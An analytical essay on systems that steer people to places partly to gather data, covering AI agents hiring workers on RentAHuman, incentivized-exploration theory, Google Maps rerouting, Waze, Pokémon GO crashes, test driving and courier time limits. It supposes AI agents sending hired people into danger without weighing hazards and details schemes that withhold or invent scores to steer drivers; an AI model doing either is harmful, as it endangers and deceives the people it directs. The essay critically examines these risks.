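An AI agent that needs information about a place can now pay a person to go there. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how it works. A developer connects an agent to the site through a programming interface or the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to use outside tools. The agent searches a directory of workers by location and hourly rate, then messages one of them or posts a public task, which the site calls a bounty. People apply, the agent picks someone, and the site holds the money. The worker sends proof, typically a photograph with a time or location attached, and the agent releases the payment once it accepts the proof.

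So even an ordinary errand returns data that the agent uses in a later decision, namely whether to pay.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper about agents that hire people, points out that a hired person can also see, hear, touch, smell and taste things for the agent. Krook gives the example of an agent that asks a courier whether some food smells bad before delivering it. The listings Krook found on RentAHuman included requests to taste a food product and to survey the quality of a high school in Haiti.

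RentAHuman sells data collection. In December 2026 its homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles and invited customers to "collect human data on autopilot". According to its launch notice, on the *RentAHuman* page of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the jobs it has handled include recording household chores to train robots and taking photographs in shops. The company also describes live "data collection tasks for AI and robotics companies" and an AI-managed laundromat, and writes that these deployments help it learn how agents hire workers, collect data and recover from failures.

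A job recording household chores is meant to collect data, since nobody would pay for it if they couldn't keep the recording. The worker knows this, so no exploration is concealed from her, although she may not know who will use the recording or why. The laundromat is harder to judge, because someone working there could think an instruction was ordinary laundry work when it was partly an experiment on the agent that gave it.

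It is also unclear how often an AI is in charge. Becher reports that the *Wired* journalist Reece Rogers tried to get work on the site but found none, even at $5 an hour. Rogers found that human founders were closely directing supposedly autonomous bots to promote their start-ups. Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500 by March.

### What the listings ask for

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the launch. Two coders read every listing independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

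Ninety-nine of the listings, or 33 percent, came in through software rather than the website. A person can also post through software, so this doesn't prove that an AI wrote them, but the timing suggests automation. The median gap between software posts was 4 minutes, compared with about 34 minutes for website posts, and one account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds.

The coders sorted the listings that raised security concerns into six classes. The largest, with 12 listings, was reconnaissance and verification, or paying people to observe or check something. Seven of the 12 came from a single automated system that had workers phone a public library and return structured answers to a program. This is a clear example of software using people to find out facts, though phoning a library is not dangerous.

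The workers had little chance of knowing who was hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software channel.

The site's homepage at the time claimed 12,049 bounties. Mehta and Deshkumar found that this was exactly the number of places for workers across the 303 listings; one listing can have hundreds. In March, Becher reported 11,300 active bounties, probably also a count of places, and more than 590,000 registered workers. On those figures there were about 50 workers for every place, so an agent could easily replace anyone who turned down a risky job.

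In a later audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined what workers have to do and hand over. The audit covered 981 listings collected on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Two coders read each listing, and a third resolved disagreements. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779 listings, more than half of which had already been cancelled. The table gives the shares most relevant to observation and data, and one listing can count in several rows.

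| What the listing asks for | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photograph | 37.1% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Work, availability or evidence on separate occasions | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

These figures do not show how many tasks were meant to collect data. The coders did not separate evidence that was the purpose of the task from evidence that only proved the worker had done it. They counted a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep the same as a photograph for a survey of shopfronts. The true share of data-collection tasks could be well below 37 percent, or it could be higher, since a written report can also be the data requested.

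Requiring proof that a task was done can create its own risk. YeckehZaare notes that a listing can require someone to travel somewhere solely to photograph the result of work done remotely. The trip only provides information to help the requester decide whether to pay, and the worker bears the risk of making it.

By the time of this audit, 72 of the 779 listings were labelled as requests from an agent or bot. Of these, 75 percent asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55 percent of the listings labelled human. This would fit the idea that agents hire people mainly for what software can't see or do. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, the labels may be wrong, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after looking at the data and presents it only as a hypothesis.

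### Danger to the person hired

No documented case shows an AI agent knowingly trading a person's safety for data. The closest example in the marketplace studies is a listing, found by Mehta and Deshkumar, that offered $10 for GPS-tagged photographs of a glacier. It came through the Model Context Protocol from an account with the display name "Claude", but accounts could change their names, and a person may have been behind it. Walking on a glacier can be dangerous, but there is no record of whether the photographs required it or whether anyone took the job.

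Listings alone could hardly prove that an agent knowingly put someone at risk to get data. Someone would need the agent's own records to see whether it recognised the danger and whether it would have sent anyone if the data had been useless to it. Both studies worked from public posts and did not follow workers to the site or count injuries, so they can't show that the work is safe either.

LabSafety Bench tests whether language models can recognise dangers in laboratory work, which is one part of the question. An agent that fails such a test may send a technician into danger without weighing the risk, because it missed the hazard. An agent that passes has shown that it can spot a hazard when asked about one, but it might still fail to consider it when the goal is to finish an experiment and the quickest way to get a reading is to have the technician lean over the flask. The strongest current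 models very probably know about hazards such as crevasses in glaciers, so I expect that failing to consider a known hazard will matter more for them than failing to recognise one.

 

Zhu and Cai observe that controlled physical experiments with AI-run equipment can show that a system works in a particular set-up, but typically reveal little about rare hazards or long unattended operation. They also distinguish the person who gives an agent its goal from the people its actions affect, who may have delegated nothing to it and need their own ways to be warned, object and get redress. A hired worker has agreed to the task but usually sees only its description, and the danger may depend on details that the agent has and the worker doesn't.

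## How a recommendation can hide exploration from the person who follows it

Someone hired through a marketplace at least reads a description of the task, but a driver using a navigation app often sees only a route, with no reason for it. The app can therefore hide exploration from the driver. *Incentivized exploration*, a branch of economics and computer science, studies how a system can use this ignorance. The system can only recommend, and the people it advises care only about their own trips, so they would refuse an option they knew looked worse.

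Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, introduced the problem with the example of Waze. They write that Waze's president and co-founder had admitted in an online video that the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. An app that did this too often would lose its users, since "no user wants to be thrust into the role of explorer", as the three put it in *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (University of Warwick, 2013), a summary for general readers.

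### Mixing exploration into good advice

In their model, travellers arrive one at a time, and each chooses once between two options. Each option has a fixed payoff that nobody knows until someone tries it. Everyone starts with the same beliefs about the likely payoffs. A traveller knows her place in line and the rule that produces the recommendations, but she sees none of the earlier results, all of which are available to the system. The system aims to maximize the average payoff across all travellers and must commit to its rule in advance.

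Suppose the system recommends the option that travellers would not have picked. The records may show that this option is better, or nobody may have tried it yet. The traveller can't tell which, so she has to judge the option by its expected quality, averaged over both situations. If that average is at least as good as what she expects from the other option, she does best to comply. A rule that always passes this test is *Bayesian incentive-compatible*. Kremer and colleagues worked out the best such rule for two options and proved that the number of travellers who end up with the worse option stays below a fixed limit, however many travellers there are.

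Publishing all the results would work less well, because travellers would then never explore. In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Aleksandrs Slivkins proves that, in that case, the chance that nobody ever tries the less popular option is at least the difference between the two options' expected payoffs.

The method works only if the dispatcher could know something that the drivers don't. In the two-road example, the known road takes 30 minutes and the new one averages 32, and everyone knows this. The first driver would refuse the new road, because the dispatcher knows no more than she does. The second driver would expect the first to have refused, so she would refuse too, as would every driver after her. Kremer and colleagues show that persuasion is possible only if the favourite might turn out worse than the other option's average.

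Drivers who don't know their place in line are easier to persuade. Suppose there are 101 of them, and the dispatcher sends the first down the new road and everyone else down whichever road proved faster. On average, 41 drivers get the new road: the first one, plus 40 percent of the other hundred. Their trips take a total of 32 + 40 × 20 = 832 minutes, or about 20.3 minutes each. A driver sent down the new road therefore expects to save almost 10 minutes, and she has only a 1 in 41 chance of being the one who explores. Kremer and colleagues found that, in general, the less precisely people know their place in line, the closer the system gets to the result it could achieve by giving orders.

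### How much exploration the advice can carry

Slivkins gives a simple recipe, which he calls hidden persuasion. With probability ε, the system recommends whatever it wants to test. Otherwise it recommends the option that looks best on its records. Travellers do best to comply if

ε < ⅓ E[G · 1{G > 0}]

Here G is the amount by which the less popular option looks better than the favourite, given the records. It is negative when the favourite looks better. The expectation E averages over everything the records might show. The term 1{G > 0} equals 1 when G is positive and 0 otherwise, so only cases in which the less popular option looks better contribute to the average.

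That expectation is the value of honest advice to a traveller who would otherwise take the favourite. The system can mix in bad advice until it has used up this benefit, and she still has no reason to ignore its recommendations. If honest advice could never change her choice, the expectation is zero and the system has no room to explore.

The proof adds up the gains and losses of a traveller who hears the less popular option recommended. Write F for the expectation above and d for the favourite's initial lead. Honest recommendations contribute (1 − ε)F. Exploring ones cost her at most ε(F + d). The total is positive when

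ε < F / (2F + d)

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the denominator is at most 3, which gives the simpler rule. That rule is sufficient but often much stricter than necessary.

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) introduced the technique and describes it as hiding one round of exploration among many rounds of exploitation. Any standard learning algorithm can run the exploring rounds, including those that favour places with little data. The same ε stays safe over time because honest advice never becomes less valuable as records accumulate. Learning is slower, however, because at an ε of 2.7 percent the algorithm chooses only about one trip in 37.

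### A worked example

*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example that could apply to a driver choosing between a main road and a back road, with each trip scored from 0 to 1. The main road's score is equally likely to be any value in that range, so it averages 0.5. The back road scores 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so it averages 0.4. Each road's score is the same for every driver.

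The first driver takes the main road, and the system records the road's score, r. The back road then looks better by G = 0.4 − r. G is positive 40 percent of the time, when r is below 0.4, and averages 0.2 in those cases. Counting G as zero otherwise, its expected value is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Slivkins's rule therefore allows an ε of up to 0.08/3, or about 2.7 percent, while the sharper condition allows up to 0.08/0.26, or about 31 percent.

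A cut-off can do better than a random draw. The system recommends the back road to the second driver whenever r is at most 0.8. In those cases r averages 0.4, exactly what she expects from the back road, so she has no reason to refuse. No rule she would follow could send her there more often, because the back road is easiest to recommend when r is lowest.

The table compares the rules for the second driver. The cut-off figures follow from the policy that Chakarov and colleagues describe, and the other figures follow from the definitions.

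| What the system does | Back road gets a trial | She gets the back road although the main road looks better | Her average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no information | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Gives honest advice | 40% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Explores with ε = 2.7% | 41.6% | 1.6% | 0.575 |
| Uses the cut-off of 0.8 | 80% | 40% | 0.50 |

With the cut-off, in the 40 percent of cases where r is between 0.4 and 0.8, the system sends her to the back road even though it estimates that road to be worse. She loses 0.2 on average in these cases. In another 40 percent, the system estimates the back road to be better, and she gains 0.2 on average. These gains and losses cancel out, so she does no better than if the app had told her nothing. Honest advice would have been worth 0.08 to her, but the system's exploration removes that entire benefit.

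The third driver can do worse. If r was above 0.8, the back road is still untried, and the system now recommends it to her. She gives up about 0.5 on average. She follows the recommendation because the system also makes it when the second driver found that the back road scores 1. Chakarov and colleagues calculate that a third driver who gets this recommendation expects to gain 0.176 by following it, although about 39 percent of such drivers are exploring.

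After that, the system has scores for both roads, and every later driver averages 0.7. If it had published every score from the start, later drivers would average 0.628, because nobody would try the back road if the main road had scored more than 0.4. Concealment therefore raises each later driver's average by 0.072. Compared with full disclosure, it lowers the second driver's average by 0.08 and the third's by 0.036, so the group's expected total is higher from the fifth driver on.

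### Drivers who have heard something

The scheme depends on the system knowing everything the driver knows. Chakarov and colleagues point out that a driver may hear a traffic report on the radio and ignore an exploratory suggestion.

In the test case, each driver has an even chance of privately knowing every earlier result, and the system can't tell who knows. Suppose the main road scored 0.6. An informed driver would refuse the back road, which averages only 0.4. A system limited to advice that every driver would accept can then never recommend the back road, so nobody finds out whether it scores 1. This happens whenever the main road scores more than 0.4, which is 60 percent of the time.

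Chakarov and colleagues make the scheme work again by letting drivers refuse. The system recommends the back road, which informed drivers ignore, and repeats the recommendation until an uninformed driver accepts. Since half of the drivers are uninformed, this takes two offers on average. The uninformed drivers therefore do all the exploring. On real roads, these might be visitors, or new couriers with no colleagues to ask.

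If the system can tell which drivers know the history, it can give those drivers the advice that is best for them and use only the others to explore. If all drivers know the history, no message can persuade them to explore, because they all take the main road whenever it scored more than 0.4.

In one of their proofs, the system invents information as well as withholding it. One road always scores 0.5, and the other could score anything from 0 to 1 but averages 0.5, so the first driver has no reason to prefer either. If she takes the uncertain road, the system sends its score to the second driver. If she takes the steady one, the system sends him an invented number between 0.5 and 1. When he receives a number above 0.5, he can't tell whether it is real. The uncertain road is better if it is and just as good on average if it isn't, so he takes it. He knows that the rule allows invented numbers,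 which makes this different from an ordinary lie, but when the number is invented, the system has still used a false score to get him onto an untested road.

### Drivers who return every day

Commuters gather their own information by driving. A comparison of two models shows how much this matters.

*Recommending Paths* (Li, Courcoubetis and Duan, 2018) studies a choice between a safe road and a risky one whose condition changes. One driver travels in each period and never returns. The platform hides all past reports and recommends whichever road is best for everyone in the long run. Li and colleagues proved that drivers will follow the recommendation even if they know the platform's algorithm and can reason backwards from its advice. The platform could always recommend the safe road, so following its advice is, on average, no worse for a driver than taking that road. In this model, hiding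 the reports is therefore enough to get drivers to explore whenever the platform recommends it.

The later paper, *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (Li and Duan, 2024), models a fixed group of drivers who travel every day, remember what they saw, and care about their own future trips. Each of the N risky roads becomes slower as more drivers use it.

Here, both sharing reports and hiding them can raise drivers' total losses to any multiple of the minimum. If the platform shares every report, drivers abandon a risky road once someone finds it in its bad state, so nobody notices when it clears. The optimal plan keeps sending a few drivers down every risky road, and when they find one that has cleared, it moves others onto it. In the worst case, that road then stays good for so long that missing it adds far more to total losses than sending those few drivers ever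 could.

If the platform hides the reports, drivers rely on their own experience and on the previous day's traffic volumes. They explore just as little and also react a day late. Adding a recommendation that depends in a fixed way on road conditions doesn't help, because drivers go by what they have seen for themselves.

Li and Duan propose a mechanism in which the platform publishes the previous day's traffic volumes but hides its estimates of the hazards. Drivers who have just found a risky road in good condition are free to stay on it. The platform gives every other driver a random recommendation. Each driver's chance of being told to take a road is very small if the road is probably bad and much larger if it is probably good.

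Suppose the two chances are 1 percent and 30 percent, and the road is equally likely to be in either condition. Of every 31 drivers who get the recommendation, 30 are going to a road that is probably good. All 31 can reasonably conclude that they are among the 30, so they all go, including the one whose road is probably bad by the platform's estimate.

The total cost under this mechanism is at most

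1 + 1 / (4N + 3)

times the optimum. With one risky road, that is 8/7, or about 14 percent above it, and with ten it is about 2 percent. Li and Duan proved that no mechanism that works only by controlling information can have a better worst case. The remaining loss comes from drivers who crowd onto roads that they have just found to be good.

They also ran a simulation with traffic data from Baidu Maps for trips to the Bund, a busy waterfront area in Shanghai. The mechanism came within 5 percent of the optimum, while sharing lost about 20 percent and hiding about 40 percent. These losses are in travel time, and this model also doesn't count injuries separately.

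### The authors' defence and its assumptions

Mansour and colleagues argue that such schemes are fair to the people in them. A traveller can always ignore the recommendation and take the option that looked best beforehand, so exploration doesn't lower anyone's expected payoff. The rule for making recommendations is public, and only the results so far are withheld from her. They compare this with medical trials, where informed consent requires telling patients some things about the trial. As Mansour and colleagues understand the rules, those things don't include the results so far.

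They also assume that the planner's goal is usually close to everyone's welfare, even if the planner is a company. Kremer and colleagues explain why, using the travel site TripAdvisor as an example. It earns money from advertising, so it wants many visitors, and it attracts them by serving the average visitor well.

The fairness claim is correct within the model, but it compares the traveller with someone who has no app. The second driver in the worked example averages 0.5 with or without the app, which is 0.08 less than a driver who gets honest advice. The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a patient in a trial has agreed to take part, while a driver may know only that she asked for directions.

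The mathematics doesn't require good intentions either. Mansour and colleagues note that their method also works for a vendor who wants to steer customers towards expensive products. It would also work for a planner who wants to study the worst options in detail, perhaps so that legislators can ban them. That planner would keep sending people to options where they do badly.

The defence also works only if travellers know the rule and the system follows it. Kremer and colleagues use TripAdvisor as an example, but they describe its ranking formula as a company secret, so travellers can't know the rule. Suppose the operator in the worked example quietly raised the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9. The main road would then average 0.45 when the system recommends the back road, so drivers who complied would lose 0.05 on average. They would keep complying as long as they believed the cut-off was still 0.8,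 and no single recommendation would reveal the change.

The scheme also depends on drivers sharing the same beliefs about the roads. A driver who thinks the back road has only a 30 percent chance of scoring 1 would refuse it unless the system lowered the cut-off to 0.6. A driver who puts the chance at 50 percent would have no reason to refuse, even if the system recommended the back road every time. Drivers who overestimate the unfamiliar road are therefore the easiest to use for exploration. Mansour and colleagues allow for some differences in belief, and *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) relies on travellers' uncertainty about their place in line instead of shared beliefs.

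Real travellers may also dislike things that the model leaves out. Slivkins lists risk aversion, reluctance to follow unexplained advice, and aversion to being singled out for exploration. A traveller who dislikes being singled out would object to the scheme even if it left her no worse off.

### When the payoff leaves out injury

The compliance argument also assumes that the payoff covers everything the traveller cares about. To make the second driver strictly prefer to comply, Chakarov and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.799 instead of 0.8. She then expects 0.4 from the back road and 0.3995 from the main road, a margin of 0.0005.

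Suppose the back road also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury that the scores leave out. This risk outweighs the margin if a serious injury is more than five times as bad as going from the best possible trip to the worst. Almost anyone would agree that it is, so she would do better to refuse. If she doesn't know about the risk, she will comply anyway, and the proof that complying is in her interest no longer applies. The margin is small because a rule that explores as much as possible uses up nearly all the benefit of its honest advice, leaving almost nothing to offset a harm that the scores leave out.

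Including the injury would reduce hidden exploration but might not end it. If the expected harm were 0.1 on the same scale, the back road would average 0.3 instead of 0.4. The cut-off would fall to 0.6, and the second driver would get a road that looks worse in 30 percent of cases instead of 40 percent. The system would be unable to persuade anyone only if the expected harm reached 0.4.

The proof by Li and colleagues has the same weakness. Their model gives black ice and congestion the same fixed penalty. Suppose following the platform's advice onto the risky road saves 2 minutes on average but adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of serious injury. The advice is then good for the driver only if she would accept a serious injury to save 40,000 minutes, about 28 days.

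Leaving injury out of the calculation doesn't always change what a driver should do. With 101 drivers who don't know their place in line, a driver sent to the new road saves 9.7 minutes on average. Only the first driver faces the extra 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury, so for a driver who doesn't know whether she is first, the extra risk is 1 in 410,000. She should still follow the recommendation unless she would give up more than about seven and a half years of her time to avoid a serious injury. But if she knew she was first, she would face the full risk and have no reason of her own to take the new road.

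## What is documented in navigation, delivery and vehicle testing

The schemes in the previous section are mainly proposals. Far less is public about what companies have done with real drivers, couriers and players. In each case, it matters who chose the assignment, who got the data, what the person knew, and whether anyone measured the danger.

### Google's routing experiment

For six months, Google researchers changed how Google Maps chose routes in ten large US cities to test whether moving a few drivers off the busiest roads would speed up traffic overall. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) calls this the first large real-world study of using navigation apps to improve traffic. The results appeared in *Nature Cities* in June 2026.

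In each city, the researchers picked about 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. On treatment days, the software penalized those segments more than usual, so it favoured other routes with similar travel times and road types. On control days, it chose routes as normal. Whole cities switched between the two from day to day because drivers share the roads. If only half of them had received altered routes on a given morning, the other half would also have had lighter traffic at the bottlenecks, and comparing the two groups would have missed much of the effect.

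Fewer than 2 percent of the observed trips got a different route. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2 percent, and fuel consumption there fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, or 0.5 percent at the busiest times. The news site SFGATE, which Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes, reported a gain of about 4.6 percent in places such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways, and travel times 0.7 percent shorter.

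These averages don't show how the rerouted drivers fared. Suppose that 2 drivers in 100 take a detour and the other 98 each save 0.7 percent of a 20-minute trip, or about 8 seconds. The group saves time overall as long as each detour adds less than about 7 minutes. Google's rule of choosing routes with similar travel times should have kept the real losses far below that, but the published gains are consistent with a small loss for the rerouted drivers.

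Google declined to tell SFGATE whether it had informed the drivers or the city authorities. Arora and Kreidieh's account mentions neither consent nor an ethics review. Drivers had some reason to assume the app was working for them alone. In Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), a Google spokesperson said its routing aimed to "provide users with the best directions". Alexandre Bayen, a Berkeley researcher who later co-wrote the *Nature Cities* paper, argued in the same article that apps should spread drivers over different routes.

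Bayen told SFGATE that the researchers "only operated at the margin", because a large improvement would tempt more people to drive and the roads would fill up again. That is a sensible reason for keeping the changes small, but their small size also made rerouted drivers unlikely to notice them.

Arora and Kreidieh report speeds, travel times and emissions, but no crash figures. The rule about similar road types gave some protection because it discouraged the software from swapping a highway for a back street. Even so, the altered routes in Atlanta moved traffic from the central highway to many smaller flows, mostly around the edge of the region. Henderson, Perry and colleagues (2017) studied the side effects of choosing routes for reasons other than speed. They listed two that could matter here: more traffic in certain neighbourhoods, and more complicated routes, which carry their own risks.

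Crashes are so rare that even a large experiment could easily miss a change in them. Suppose that 2 trips in 100,000 normally end in a crash and that new routes raise this to 2.2. An experiment would need about 82 million trips on each set of routes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Google Research's *Introducing Mobility AI* describes using hard braking, which is strongly correlated with crashes, to find high-risk locations. If hard braking were 100 times as common as crashes and also rose by a tenth, about 820,000 trips on each set of routes would be enough.

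The altered routes had a data-collection motive in the sense defined earlier, because the researchers would have had no experiment without recording the results. But the motive was the researchers' and not the software's, since the software would have given each driver the same route even if the recording had been switched off. On a treatment day, it penalized a list of roads that the researchers had chosen in advance. They chose those roads for their congestion, and did not set out to send anyone somewhere unfamiliar.

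### Waze and the unmapped road

The company behind Waze, the navigation app that Google bought in 2013, wanted drivers on unfamiliar roads. According to Ephrati's report on a talk by co-founder Uri Levine, the map in the first versions was essentially blank. Users created it by driving while the app sent their location to the company.

Waze used a game to fill gaps in its maps. *Waze*, a guide published by the travel site GoNOMAD when the app had full base maps for only 13 countries, describes cupcake icons that appeared on less-developed parts of the map. Drivers earned extra points for driving over them.

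A cupcake works like the exploration bonus inside an algorithm, except that the driver can see it. Either could lead her to a new housing estate or to a track that local people avoid in winter. With a cupcake, she decides whether the points are worth the trip, and she knows that it isn't advice about the fastest way home. There seem to be no published crash figures for drivers who went after cupcakes.

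It is much harder to establish whether Waze has sent drivers to test roads without telling them. The closest thing to an admission is still a remark in a video that Kremer and colleagues attribute to the company's president. They give no figures for how often it happened or on what kind of road.

Waze's own statements are about congestion. The company told the San Francisco television station ABC7 News, in *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*, that it directs drivers away from crowded places and does not "send everyone down the same route". That policy could put a driver on a quiet side street even if the company wanted no data from that street.

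A Waze driver can't check from her phone why a route was chosen. *Routing server*, a page by the app's user community, explains that the company's server calculates the route and sends it to the phone. The page warns that what outsiders know about the server may be incomplete or out of date. It lists settings for avoiding toll roads, major highways and dirt roads. Avoiding dirt roads would keep a driver off some of the worst unfamiliar roads, but none of the listed settings lets her refuse a route chosen to gather data.

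### Pokémon GO

The best crash evidence for an app that draws people to particular places comes from Pokémon GO, a game released in July 2016. Players move around the real world to catch virtual creatures. They use up ammunition as they play and can refill it for free only near designated spots called PokéStops.

The game's maker, Niantic, chose these spots partly from crowdsourced data, according to Fortune (2016). One was the gazebo in Cleveland that had become a makeshift memorial after a police officer shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice there. The data evidently showed that the gazebo was a landmark but not why people went there.

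Faccio and McConnell, in *Death by Pokémon GO*, studied what the PokéStops did to traffic in Tippecanoe County, Indiana. A PokéStop works within about 50 metres, so a driver at 50 kilometres an hour has roughly seven seconds to tap and swipe the screen. She also has to unlock her phone on the way in. If drivers were doing this, crashes should have risen more near PokéStops than elsewhere once the game came out. Faccio and McConnell measured the difference:

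extra crashes = change near PokéStops − change elsewhere

Faccio and McConnell had police reports on 11,355 crashes with known coordinates, from March 2015 to November 2016. These covered 4,708 places over 641 days, or about 3 million combinations of place and day. Crashes in the county rose from 17.25 a day before Pokémon GO's release to 19.26 a day after it. They attributed 134 extra crashes near PokéStops, 31 injuries and two deaths to the game in its first 148 days. The 134 crashes made up 47 percent of the county's increase.

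Crashes rose significantly more near PokéStops than near Gyms, which suggests that people were playing while driving. Gyms are locations where players fight battles that last several minutes. A Gym covers the same area as a PokéStop, but it is practically impossible to finish a battle while driving past. The study compared the two to test whether PokéStops had simply attracted more cars, driven by people who parked before they played. If extra traffic were the whole explanation, crashes should have risen about equally near both.

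Purdue University is in the county, and the game came out during its summer break, so the study also accounted for university holidays. The estimated effect was largest when Faccio and McConnell narrowed the period around the release, which left less room for unrelated events to interfere. The evidence is strong for one county, but their national cost estimate of $2.0 billion to $7.3 billion is much less reliable because it extrapolates from a place with an unusual number of students.

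The 134 crashes are a statistical estimate, not a police count of drivers who had the game open. CGTN's *Pokémon GO and drive caused millions in damages in one county* wrongly reported that 134 of the 286 crashes in those 148 days were near PokéStops. The police data include 2,850 crashes for the period, and 286 is roughly the increase.

Other research on phones and crashes has had mixed results. Faccio and McConnell describe an earlier study of California, where calls became much cheaper at nine in the evening. Drivers used their phones more after nine, but crashes did not increase. In *Smartphones, Online Music Streaming, and Traffic Fatalities*, Patel, Worsham and colleagues (2026) found that on days when major albums came out, music streaming in the United States rose by nearly 40 percent and traffic deaths by nearly 15 percent. Album releases don't direct people to particular places,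 so a good part of the danger in Pokémon GO may have come from players looking at their screens rather than from where the game sent them.

SDSU's *Gotta Crash Em All?* (2016) describes a study that found 14 accidents and more than 110,000 cases of potentially distracted drivers or pedestrians in ten days. The researchers suggested making Pokémon Go unplayable at driving speed. In November 2016, according to CGTN, an update stopped players from using PokéStops at more than 30 miles per hour. That limit is almost exactly the speed in Faccio and McConnell's seven-second example, so drivers in slow city traffic could still play.

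In 2020 Niantic began to reward players for scanning PokéStops with their phone cameras, and in November 2024 it announced that it was using such scans to build an AI model of physical space. The company said that scanning was optional and that merely walking around with the game did not train the model. The Indiana crashes happened about four years before the scanning began, so the scanning did not cause them. But they show that a small reward tied to a place can be enough to get people hurt, and a company that wanted data could offer the same kind of reward.

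### Test drivers

The acknowledged purpose of a vehicle test trip is to collect data. On 18 March 2018, an Uber car in Tempe was driving an established test route that Uber had chosen, collecting data that Uber would keep. It was on its second loop when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel, whose job was to supervise the software, was looking at her phone.

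The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on the company's safety culture. Raji and Dobbe instead write that the board declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which made the job harder to do well and left her as the only person in the car to blame.

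In 2024, *Business Insider* reported on Project Rodeo, a Tesla test-driving programme. Former drivers said their trainers had encouraged them to let the car's software continue for as long as possible before taking over, so that engineers could see what it would do.

When a driver takes over early, the record ends before anyone knows whether the software would have corrected itself. Each second she waits makes the record more useful but leaves her less room to stop. At 40 miles per hour, the car travels about 18 metres per second.

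Waiting to intervene also relies on the driver's ability to take over at short notice, which people are bad at. In the fatal Florida crash of 2016, the driver, an ordinary Tesla owner, could have overridden Autopilot at any time. Raji and Dobbe recount that he was not prepared to act once the danger was close, and that investigators found the car's steering-wheel check on his attention ineffective. A trained test driver should do better. But if she is instructed to hold back, she deliberately gives up some of that advantage, and other people on the road share the risk without knowing about the instructions.

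The reporting on Project Rodeo is based on drivers' accounts, and there are no public figures for how many crashes or near misses the waiting caused. If the accounts are accurate, this is the clearest case here of someone trading physical safety for data. However, people made that decision, not an AI system, and they told the drivers about it.

### Couriers and the shrinking time limit

In China, delivery software learned from couriers' speed and then set them shorter time limits, according to *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, a widely read investigation published by the magazine *Renwu* in September 2020. The magazine reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre food delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018.

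Riders who were late lost income, so they rode faster, sometimes through red lights or against the traffic. Their faster trips went into the data, and shorter times then looked feasible. A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that the software sets each new limit 5 percent above the average time of recent deliveries, and that riders, to be safe, finish in 90 percent of the limit on average. Each update then multiplies the limit by

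1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945

and an hour shrinks to about 38 minutes after eight updates. The two percentages are invented, and the companies' real formulas were more complicated. But the software in this example does nothing more sinister than add a small margin to what riders have already achieved.

A rider who runs a red light safely adds a fast delivery to the records, but one who gets hit by a car may add nothing, as with the crashed drivers described earlier.

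According to Shanghai police figures cited by *Renwu*, a delivery rider was killed or injured every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017. The figures show that the work was dangerous, but not how much of the danger came from the time limits, because the number of riders was also growing quickly.

The companies responded within a day or so. Ele.me announced a button that would let customers offer to wait 5 or 10 minutes longer, and Meituan said it would give riders 8 minutes of flexibility. Many readers objected that Ele.me was asking customers to fix the company's own rules. In July 2021, Chinese regulators told platforms to relax delivery times and not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders. Meituan then explained that it calculates several time estimates for each order and uses the longest. It later promised to phase out deductions for late deliveries by the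 end of 2025.

Taking the longest estimate weakens the loop if at least one estimate doesn't depend on riders' recent speeds. If all the estimates came from the same recent trips, they could all shrink together.

The companies collected this data as a by-product of deliveries. The software did not explore by sending riders down unfamiliar streets to see how long they took, and each order would have gone out even if nobody had kept the timings. The assignments therefore had no data-collection motive under the earlier definition. The harm came from what the companies later did with the data, so switching off exploration would not have protected these riders.

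### People paid openly to collect data

DoorDash now pays couriers through its Tasks programme for data-gathering jobs that are separate from deliveries. Other companies pay people to record training data for robots by wearing cameras on their heads while they do housework or factory work.

These workers, like the people who record chores through RentAHuman, know what they are selling. They can weigh the pay against the trouble and turn the job down without losing a delivery. DoorDash's couriers had much less information during the randomised batching test, because an order from a random setting looked like any other.

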